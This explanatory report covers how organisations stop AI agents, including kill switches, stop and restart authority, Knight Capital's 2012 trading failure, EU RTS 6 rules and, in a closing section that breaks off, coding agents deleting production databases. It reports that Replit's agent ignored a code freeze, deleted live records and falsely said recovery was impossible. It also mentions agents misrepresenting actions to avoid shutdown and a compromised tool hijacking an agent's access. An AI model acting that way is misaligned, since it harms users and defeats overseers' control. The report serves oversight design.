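# Who can stop an AI agent at work: compliance officers, kill switches and accountable humans

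## The people and controls involved in stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change code, answer customers and update records, often without a person confirming each step. When an agent goes wrong, someone has to stop it, find out what it has done, repair the damage and decide whether it may run again. These tasks usually fall to different people, who need different powers. "Kill switch", the popular term for the first task, covers several technical actions that affect a half-finished job in quite different ways.

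### What an agent consists of

Four parts of an agent matter most to anyone trying to stop it. The model is the AI system that interprets the situation and chooses the next step. The instructions are the text that sets the agent's task and limits. The tools are the connections through which it acts, such as a database it can write to, a mailbox or a bank's payment interface. The credentials are the keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that give it access to those systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds memory, planning, the protocols that link agents to tools and to one another, and a layer of controls and logging.

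Instructions are the weakest way to intervene. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that a system enforces by fixed rules, because blocking an agent's access to a tool is more reliable than prompting the agent not to use it. By the same logic, typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is only a request, and a company should not count it as a control.

IMDA also separates an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal). An agent that can only read invoices does little that would need undoing, however freely it plans, but one that can release payments can do lasting harm even while following a strict procedure if its data is false.

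An agent's credentials determine how far a failure can reach. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says an agent's "blast radius" includes its API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (permissions to act on a user's behalf), SSH keys (for logging in to servers) and any open sessions. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any human user's. IMDA would tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and keep all agent identities in one central system. Without such a system, someone trying to cut off one agent may not know which keys to withdraw.

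*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that companies never change, share among several agents or protect badly. Sharing keys also makes it harder to stop one agent alone. If an invoice agent and the payroll software use the same key, withdrawing it halts both. The paper also notes that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, and that operators cannot always see them. Stopping only the parent agent may leave its sub-agents running.

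### Deployer and provider

The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own work. The provider is the company that develops the model or agent and supplies it to deployers. IMDA divides the supply side into model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the firms that assemble the finished system, and notes that one organisation can have several of these roles. A bank that builds its own agent on a purchased model is both the system's provider and its deployer.

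The provider and the deployer can stop different things. The provider can switch off its own service or suspend a customer's account, but it usually cannot access the customer's ledger. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that the provider also does not control copies of a model that others run independently. The deployer can block the agent from its ledger but may be unable to halt a program that runs on the provider's machines.

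Accountability for the result rests more clearly with the deployer. *Responsible AI Governance Starts With Ownership* (Kelley, 2026) compares the provider to a bank, which is responsible for the vault but not for a customer who gives a stranger the login details. Kelley is an executive at a company that sells AI security, and her subject here is AI in employment decisions, but IMDA also holds that organisations deploying agents of any kind, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable. It advises deployers to ask providers for narrowly scoped keys, an identity token for each agent and logs of every tool call. If a provider cannot supply these, IMDA advises limiting the agent's use or finding another provider. A deployer can unintentionally give up its ability to stop an agent, and discover only during an incident that the provider alone can halt it.

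### Who does what

The agent owner is the named person in the deploying organisation who answers for what one agent does. IMDA describes a close equivalent at PwC Singapore, the "use case owner" of a three-agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. This person confirms that the use serves a real business need and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. Kelley says a system should not go live unless someone owns the decision.

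Stop authority is the recognised power to halt an agent without first asking permission. A clerk who sees a fault but has to find a manager does not have it. The authority and the technical means to stop an agent can also belong to different people. An engineer with access to the servers may be able to end the program but fear the consequences of doing so, while a compliance officer may have the right to demand a halt but no way to carry it out.

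Kelley would divide the power to stop AI systems by subject. Compliance and legal staff could halt decisions that affect workers' rights or that nobody can adequately explain, and security staff could halt a deployment when access controls or the origin of data are unclear. She wants companies to agree on specific triggers beforehand, because vague ones leave teams debating who is responsible during an incident. Much of her argument concerns whether to launch a system, when there is time to hold a meeting. There is very little time to halt an agent that is sending payments, which strengthens her case for agreeing on triggers early.

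Restart authority is the power to decide that a halted agent may run again. *Gulf News* argues that companies should decide before an incident who can stop an agent and who can restart it, since technical teams know how to disconnect a system while business and risk teams know what the interruption will affect. There is a reasonable case for letting many people stop an agent but few restart it, because a mistaken stop causes some delay while a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm.

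The security team protects the agent and the systems around it. IMDA assigns these teams to set baseline safeguards, attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses and respond to incidents. They often have the technical means to stop an agent, since they can withdraw keys and close network routes. The incident lead coordinates containment, preservation of evidence, notification and repair after a failure. Security staff often fill this role, though much of the work is outside security and involves banks, customers, lawyers and regulators.

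The incident lead depends on the audit trail, which records what an agent did, under whose authority, and who approved or stopped it. This record can be misleading, as in a hypothetical case described by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert, and the log looks legitimate because every entry carries a trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend, among other measures, that companies run agents where they cannot write to the logs and check agents' reports against separate monitoring.

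IMDA gives an example of how a company can divide the work internally among four groups: senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Their duties include escalation, monitoring and reporting faults, but IMDA doesn't explicitly give any group the power to halt a running agent. A company that copied the list would still have to decide who holds that power.

### The three lines

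Compliance staff and internal auditors also oversee the work. Compliance staff advise the organisation on following laws and regulations and monitor whether it does so. They are independent of the business they monitor. Internal auditors check whether controls work, and are independent of both the business and the compliance staff.

Auditors place these groups in the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, replaced its earlier position paper on the model with a new version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the new version. The first line is management and operating staff, who own the risks of their daily work and run the controls. The second line is specialist staff who advise, monitor and challenge the first line.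 The third is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and reports to the board. For an invoice agent, the finance department and the agent owner belong to the first line and the compliance function to the second.

The security team is harder to place, since it runs some controls itself and monitors how others run theirs. The model allows for this. Chartered IIA's *New lines* explained that the lines in the 2020 version are roles, not departments, and that one person or team may hold a mix of them.

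Keeping monitors apart from operators helps avoid conflicts of interest. A finance manager whose targets depend on invoices going out on time has a motive to treat a strange payment as a glitch and let the agent finish its run. Banking supervisors adopted a principle to address this concern long before AI agents existed. In 2005, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, issued compliance principles urging banks to keep compliance staff out of positions where their duties might conflict, as *Risk.net* reported in *Basel Committee outlines banks’ compliance structure*. Open Risk Manual's *Compliance Principles* lists the independence of the compliance function among those principles, along with periodic review of its work by internal audit. The committee's internal audit guidelines, published by BIS, require auditors to be independent of the activities they audit and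 able to take their findings directly to the board.

Under the compliance guidelines that BIS publishes, senior management resolves compliance problems and the compliance function assists. Read strictly, this means a compliance officer can recommend halting an AI agent, but a manager has to order it. Kelley would let compliance officers order the halt themselves. The objection is that halting an invoice run is an operating decision, and compliance officers who make operating decisions end up monitoring their own decisions.

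The objection is a good reason not to let compliance staff run an agent from day to day. It is a weaker objection to an emergency stop, because a compliance officer who stops the agent does not choose whom to pay or how, and returns those decisions to the people responsible for them. The conflict is greater at the restart, because a compliance officer who declares the agent fit to run would later have to monitor the results of that judgement. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by letting compliance stop an agent while management decides whether to restart it.

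In Mims's summary, internal audit, the third line, takes on neither management responsibility nor decision-making authority. An auditor who notices wrong payments going out therefore has to call someone who can stop them.

### Five acts behind one name

A kill switch is any control that halts an agent immediately, whether a person or an automatic rule triggers it. A circuit breaker is a kill switch that triggers automatically when the agent crosses a preset limit, such as a maximum spend or number of requests per minute. In practice, products and guidance use "halt" for at least five different actions.

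Pausing temporarily halts an agent and preserves its working memory. The trade publication TechTarget describes a "soft pause" that suspends one task or queue of transactions without crashing the agent, so staff can correct the problem and resume.

Terminating an agent ends its running program. This is more final than pausing it, but it may not stop all of the agent's work, because a scheduler may restart the agent or its sub-agents may keep running. The agent's working memory may also be lost before the incident lead can copy it.

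Revocation withdraws the credentials and permissions an agent uses to reach other systems. The program may still be running, but the other systems reject its requests. How soon they do so depends partly on how long the agent's tokens stay valid and how often those systems check its permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of systems that check permission once, at start-up, and then rely on that approval for every later request.

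Cutting network connections isolates the agent even if it holds credentials nobody knew about. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and that stopping the AI process may not be enough. The agency asks for controls that quickly restrict network access and break the link between the agent and the machines running its model. Without that link the agent cannot choose a next step, although a simple script it has already started might keep running. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this advice to 20 August and says the NCSC will replace it with formal guidance.

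Rollback means undoing changes that an agent has already made, for instance by restoring a database from an earlier copy. The Australian centre and its partners also use the word for returning the agent itself to a version that behaved well, which does not undo the agent's earlier changes to the database.

Vendors and writers often combine these acts. *TechTarget*'s "hard stop", for example, ends the program, closes its connections and withdraws its keys. Combining them suits an emergency, but staff who press the button should know which acts it performs. IMDA recommends matching the response to the alert: a scheduled review for minor alerts, a temporary halt for serious ones until a person has reviewed them, and termination with a fallback for a catastrophic failure. A fallback is a manual or simpler process that continues the work while the agent is stopped.

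Whichever way an agent is stopped, the control should sit outside it. *TechTarget* justifies this by claiming that an agent able to ignore a kill switch will do so, but the evidence it offers does not support so strong a claim. The Australian centre and its partners warn only that an agent can misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and that possibility is enough to justify the rule. *TechTarget* also says that if the switch reaches the agent over a network and the network fails, the agent should drop into a locked or limited mode. IMDA similarly advises that systems refuse an action by default when no human supervisor is reachable.

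### An invented example: the invoice agent at 10:00

In this invented case, a manufacturer's agent has 100 supplier payments to make in one day. Soon after 9:00, it acts on a forged email and replaces the bank details of one supplier, which bills each delivery separately. At 10:00, an accounts clerk who is authorized to stop the agent notices the change and does so. By then, 20 payments are unsent, 30 are queued at the bank for release at noon, and 50 have settled. Two of the unsent payments, three of the queued ones and four of the settled ones are addressed to the false account.

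| Act at 10:00 | 20 unsent payments | 30 payments queued at the bank | 50 settled payments | False bank details in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Wait; the agent sends them if someone resumes it | Go out at noon | No change | Remain |
| Terminate | Stay unsent, unless a scheduler restarts the agent | Go out at noon | No change | Remain |
| Revoke access | The bank refuses new instructions from the agent | Go out at noon | No change | Remain |
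| Cut the network | Cannot leave; may go when the connection returns | Go out at noon | No change | Remain |
| Roll back | Staff can discard the batch and rebuild it | Staff can ask the bank to cancel before noon | Staff can only ask for the money back | Staff restore the earlier record |

The bank accepted the 30 queued instructions while the agent's credentials were valid, so nothing the company does to the agent afterwards will cancel them. Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical case to argue that a business must check whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Here, someone with their own bank mandate has two hours to ask the bank to cancel the payments. If the company had routed all its bank access through the agent's credentials, revoking them at 10:00 would also have removed its means of cancelling.

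Cancelling all 30 would leave 27 legitimate payments unmade. To cancel only the three bad ones, the company needs an audit trail good enough to identify them before noon. It has no technical way to reverse the four bad payments that have settled, so it depends on the banks and on whoever holds the account to get that money back.

The order of the steps also matters. If staff restore the supplier's record while the agent is still running, the agent may read the forged email again and write the false details back. If the security team terminates the agent before saving its working memory, the incident lead may never learn why the agent trusted the email. A sensible sequence might be to pause the agent, revoke its access, call the bank, copy the evidence and only then repair the ledger. But a company whose agent was still sending money through a route nobody understood would cut the network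 first and accept the loss of evidence.

Suppliers still expect to be paid while the agent is stopped, so two clerks process the urgent invoices by hand, if they still know how. IMDA warns that staff can lose the ability to perform critical processes manually once agents have taken them over. Compliance staff check whether any law or contract requires the company to notify anyone. The finance director, who has the authority to restart the agent, waits until staff have corrected the record, accounted for all 100 payments and made sure the agent can no longer access the forged email.

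Internal audit will later ask why an agent that pays invoices could also change bank details. *Gulf News* recommends separating those permissions. IMDA would also make the agent wait for a person to approve or reject irreversible steps, such as payments. That check depends on the person's attention, which can weaken through automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much after it has worked well.

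### Five questions for any organisation

The outcome of the invoice case depended on a few arrangements that the manufacturer either had or lacked before 10:00. Five questions can identify these arrangements, and the same questions apply equally to a trading firm, a bank or a software company.

1. Who may stop the agent? The answer should name people who can act without permission and who have the technical means, including at night and when the agent runs on a provider's machines.
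2. On what trigger? It may be a number that trips a circuit breaker, an alert from monitoring software or a clerk's suspicion. A trigger that demands proof will come late.
3. How fast? *TechTarget* wants a kill switch to act within fractions of a second. For the manufacturer the deadline that counted was noon, and the time the clerk took to notice counted for more than the speed of the switch.
4. Who must be told? The list can include the agent owner, the incident lead, the provider, the bank, customers and regulators, and some of them can still limit the damage if they hear early.
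5. Who may restart it? The answer should name the person and the checks that must come first, because pressure to resume grows with every hour of manual work.

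## Knight Capital and the kill-switch rules for algorithmic trading

Securities firms had to answer these questions long before companies had AI agents. A trading algorithm is a program that sets some part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Traditional ones follow fixed rules and do no open-ended planning, but like AI agents they act many times a minute without human approval. On 1 August 2012, one such program at Knight Capital, an American broker, ran out of control for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The European Union later adopted detailed rules on who must be able to halt an algorithm, who monitors it and who may turn it back on.

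### What happened on 1 August 2012

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Some of those trades went through an automated router called SMARS, which took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it.

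Knight changed the router's code so that its customers could join a retail order programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening on 1 August. It installed the new code over several days, starting on 27 July. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Flagged orders ran the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth they ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customer's order was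 full. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were full, but the router never received that information.

The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders, all small, but they led to over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 executions per customer order and 1,500 a second. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives over 4 million as the number of orders sent. The SEC's order uses that figure for executions and says only that "millions" of orders were sent.

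By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. Its loss on these positions averaged about $10 million per minute of the malfunction. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

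### The warnings and the failed repair

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned a separate set of orders, for trading before the official opening, but the same installation mistake had caused them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC treats them as a missed chance to find the fault before the opening. Staff also did not use them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

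When the market opened, senior staff noticed a growing position on PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool. The unwanted shares were piling up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but PMON could not stop orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from.

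Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still held Power Peg and began running it for incoming orders.

The team rolled back the new code without first halting the software. They reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble had begun on its first day, but they were wrong, and because the router was still connected, removing the code multiplied the number of faulty servers. If they had disconnected the router first, they would have lost only time.

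Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and none for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In its findings, the SEC did not identify who finally stopped the router or explain how, and it described no role for compliance staff in that morning's events. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit, but Knight had not given the router an automatic halt.

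Engineers who understand a system may be slow to disconnect it because they expect to find the fault soon. Disconnecting a broker of Knight's size would also have been costly and visible. A written rule could have taken the decision out of the engineers' hands, for instance by requiring them to disconnect the router whenever its outgoing orders exceeded what customers had asked for, but Knight had no control that compared the two.

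### The Market Access Rule and the chief executive's signature

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and only authorised people may have access to the trading systems. SEC staff add in their published answers on the rule that surveillance personnel must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

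None of these duties expressly requires a kill switch. The SEC still found that Knight lacked one, under the rule's general requirement for controls and supervisory procedures that manage the risks of market access. WilmerHale points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to look to the Knight order to learn how much the rule covered.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded, together with business and technology staff, that they were sufficient. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order. A year later, the department's written description of the firm's systems was still incomplete. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures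 required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated real price quotes from it on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not use the accident to review whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

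The Market Access Rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls and procedures comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The SEC accepted that his wording was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance, but it still found a violation because a firm can have a process for complying and fail to comply.

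The reviews behind the certificate were a more serious failure than its wording, which did not cause the loss. A correctly worded certificate would have been false. A chief executive can't personally inspect eight servers, so the certificate's reliability depends on the questions other people ask before the chief executive signs it.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to its press release (2013). The penalty equals about 70 seconds of losses at that morning's average rate, so the trading loss was a far greater deterrent than the fine. The settlement also required an independent consultant to examine Knight's software development, automated capital limits and incident response. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without SEC staff approval, and the consultant had to return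 after the changes to check that they were working.

### Who can stop an algorithm under EU law

The EU's rules are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6 (RTS is short for regulatory technical standard). It has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use trading algorithms, and it supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets.

RTS 6 also remains in force in the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, publishes the current text of the chapter on resilience in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). An FCA instrument (2025) amended the regulation from 23 October 2025. In Article 9, it replaced references to EU legislation with UK ones and left the firm's duties unchanged. Two weeks earlier, in *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025), the FCA had announced a wider transfer of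 MiFID requirements into its own rulebook, also without a change of policy. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes a minor proposed change, open for consultation until 6 November 2026, that would remove some short-selling markers from the records RTS 6 requires.

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, trading desk or client responsible. The recitals in a draft, *RTS 6* (2015), link the two duties, since a firm that cannot trace its orders cannot withdraw only the bad ones.

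Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones. Article 14 also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or system itself, a policy on using the kill function, and another way of managing the remaining orders and positions. Firms must be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading and must test these arrangements every year.

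The requirement for an orderly shutdown guards against harm from the stop itself. Suppose an algorithm buys shares in Paris and sells a matching futures contract in Frankfurt to limit the firm's loss if the price falls. If someone cancels all orders between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without that protection. Stopping an AI agent can cause a similar problem if it has removed goods from one warehouse's records but not yet added them to another's.

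Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill function or contact with someone who has it. They must also understand in general terms how the algorithms work and be able to reach the people responsible for each one. Article 3(4) requires firms to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms when trading becomes disorderly or they suspect market abuse. A firm can satisfy both articles even if its compliance officers cannot stop an algorithm themselves and have to call someone who can.

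### Monitoring, automatic limits and restart

Article 16 requires real-time monitoring of algorithmic trading by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk management or risk control function that does not report to that trader. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, under 0.2% of its total loss. The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

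Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. Firms must also test their contact procedures for emergencies outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

Some controls are automatic. Article 15 requires firms to block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and to cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. Under Article 15(3), firms must also count how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The regulation does not specify which department that person must come from or what they must check first. It is stricter about individual blocked orders. A firm may send one only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function has verified it and a designated individual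 has authorised it.

Article 9 requires firms to review all these arrangements once a year. The risk management function writes a validation report and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. Internal audit, where the firm has one, audits the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix the deficiencies. The review includes a stress test, required by Article 10, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test also covers the kill function and the monitoring. It should expose faults like PMON's, which produced inaccurate reports when volumes rose.

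Compliance with these rules is uneven. The FCA reviewed ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that self-assessments and validation had improved. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* adds that most firms understood their obligations but differed widely in how well they met them, with weaknesses in governance, testing and deployment. After years under detailed rules, some firms still had trouble with the kind of work that went wrong at Knight.

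### ESMA on buttons, blocks and suppliers

Firms asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors in the EU, whether Article 12 required a single button that would cancel every order in every asset class. ESMA replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it did not. A firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and procedures, but a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

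A company with agents on several platforms could apply the same test. Halting all the agents may take six different technical steps, but the company would still pass if one person can order all six without needing approval for each.

In February 2026 ESMA published further non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, partly in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and a later review of firms' controls. The review found that practices differed and were not always robust.

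ESMA closely describes Knight's fault without naming the firm. It says firms should check the running total of child orders as well as the size of each one, because a series of acceptable child orders can add up to far more than the parent order. Checking the total prevents an algorithm caught in a loop from exceeding the original amount. Power Peg was missing the counter that performed this check. An invoice agent needs a similar control, since a limit of €5,000 per payment will not stop it from paying the same €4,000 bill fifty times.

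ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block stops the order, and traders may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit thoroughly. Risk management and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limit. A block doesn't count as hard if a trader can get past it by splitting the order into smaller pieces.

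ESMA says the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader independently. At Knight, mostly technology staff handled the emergency. By ESMA's standard, they could still carry out a halt, but the firm should not have relied on them as its independent check.

According to the briefing, an investment firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and its contract with the supplier should allow it to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. These terms would transfer to a contract for an AI agent more easily than most of the trading rules would.

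ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and advises supervisors to examine firms' use of it under the existing articles. It reasons that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, because compliance staff are required to understand the algorithms in general terms. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a rule required a review only after a "major update", firms could make such a change without triggering one.

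### Should compliance staff hold the switch?

Article 2 lets each firm choose whether its compliance staff control the kill switch themselves or have a reliable way to contact someone who does.

The need for speed is a reason to give whoever is watching the system direct access to the kill switch, whether or not that person is a compliance officer. If a compliance officer at Knight had spotted the problem and needed three minutes to find someone able to act, those minutes would have cost about $30 million on average. But at most firms the trader and the risk control staff are watching, and a compliance officer may learn of a trading loss later than they do.

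The case for giving compliance officers direct access to the kill switch is stronger when an algorithm is breaking the law and making money. For example, it might place large orders and cancel them before they trade, to give other investors a false impression of demand. The firm's positions stay small and its profits rise, so the algorithm doesn't trigger the risk limits and the trader has an incentive to leave it running. Under Article 13, monitoring staff must report suspicious trading to the compliance function, which must assess it and take appropriate action. Without direct access, the compliance officer has to persuade someone on the trading side to stop the algorithm, and that person may lose money by agreeing.

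Critics of direct access can argue that compliance staff know too little about the algorithms to use a kill switch safely. RTS 6 requires only a general understanding, and an officer with that level of knowledge might cancel the protective half of a trade and leave the other half in place. Knight's compliance department had helped review the firm's controls and had overlooked the router, so there is little reason to think it would have recognised the fault at 9:31.

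Knight's engineers, however, knew far more about the router and kept it connected while they worked on it. Someone who cannot diagnose a fault is less tempted to repair the system while it is running. Stopping a system safely takes much less knowledge than fixing it, provided the firm has worked out beforehand what a stop does to half-finished trades. Articles 12 and 14 already require most of that preparation.

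There are also practical objections to giving more people access to the kill function. Each person added means another account that an attacker could steal or a colleague could misuse, and Article 18 requires firms to restrict the number of people with critical access to their systems. If five people hold the switch, each may assume that another is about to use it. The conflict between operating and monitoring also arises here, and EU law addresses a similar problem in its rules on the independence of data protection officers.

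On balance, a trading firm has good reason to let compliance staff halt a single algorithm when they suspect market abuse, but to leave shutting down all trading to the independent risk control staff, because they can see the firm's positions and know what it will still own afterwards. The officer who halts the algorithm should record the reason and leave the restart to someone else.

Many companies that deploy AI agents have no counterpart to the risk control function in Article 16, so nobody outside the business unit watches the agent in real time. The compliance officer there may be the only person close to the agent who is independent of its results, which makes the case for direct access to the kill switch stronger than at a bank or a broker. But a switch is of little use to an officer who sees the agent's activity only in a monthly report, so the company would also have to provide alerts.

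### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An unexecuted order is unusually easy to stop because it sits at an exchange in a standard form, the firm can withdraw it with a standard message, and usually nobody has relied on it yet. RTS 6 can therefore require every firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and a supervisor can check whether the firm is able to do so.

Most of an AI agent's actions have no equivalent of that message. An agent may send an email, change a customer's address, grant a colleague access to a folder or accept a supplier's terms, and each would need a different remedy. The company can restore the address if it kept the old one. It can withdraw access to the folder, but a colleague who has already read the files will still know what they contain. It can't take back the email, and the supplier may hold it to the terms. Even in trading, the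 kill function works only on orders that have not been executed. Knight's losses came from completed trades, which Article 12 does not cover.

The automatic limits used in trading carry over only partly to AI agents. Knight's router did harm by repeating orders, so a counter or a cap on total volume would have caught it early. An AI agent can do serious damage with one permitted action of ordinary size, such as sending a confidential contract to the wrong customer. No limit on price or volume would block that, and a five-second alert would arrive after the customer had the file, so the company has to intervene before the agent acts.

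A draft recital in *RTS 7* (2015), the companion standard for trading venues, calls for venues as well as their members to have a kill function for unexecuted orders. With this function, an exchange can cancel a broker's waiting orders if the broker loses control of its own systems. A bank can sometimes do the same for an agent's payments, but no outside party can do it for an agent that edits files or writes to customers.

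The organisational rules depend much less on the nature of an order. A company could adopt Article 15(3) for an AI agent almost unchanged, by setting in advance a limit that disables the agent and naming a person who must re-enable it. It could also copy the annual test and the out-of-hours contact list. To copy Article 12, it would first have to list every tool the agent can use and find out who can reverse each tool's actions and how long they have.

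## Coding agents that deleted production databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, the live data behind its product. An agent in the code editor Cursor did the same to PocketOS in April 2026. Nobody halted either agent in time to prevent the loss, and both companies learned how long they had to reverse an agent's actions only after the deletions. Both eventually got their data back.

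### SaaStr and Replit, July 2025

SaaStr runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reproduces a press report, the app was a front end for a database of business contacts.

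Lemkin had ordered a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to production systems. According to the agent's explanation, quoted by 80 Level, a project file also told it to make no more changes without explicit permission. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

None of this restricted what the agent could do. At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr writes that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent from changing the database, but he could only ask it not to.

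During the freeze, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It later wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run a command it thought was safe. Because the agent composed this explanation after the event, it is weaker evidence than a log. It also leaves open whether something had gone wrong before the command, since the database supposedly already looked empty. PC Gamer reports that the agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but that phrase is not a measurement.

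When Lemkin returned to the project and discovered the loss, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. But the rollback worked, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. The Stack reports that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. An incident lead should therefore check recovery options with the supplier or in its documentation rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

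SaaStr asked itself "Our fault?" and admitted it had never imagined that testing and live use shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure "unacceptable", according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and within days the company began separating the databases for testing and live use.

According to Replit's current documentation, *Production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. Changes to the database's structure reach the live data when the user publishes the app and approves them. But if the user has renamed a table and does not confirm the rename when asked, the data in that table will be lost.

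### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

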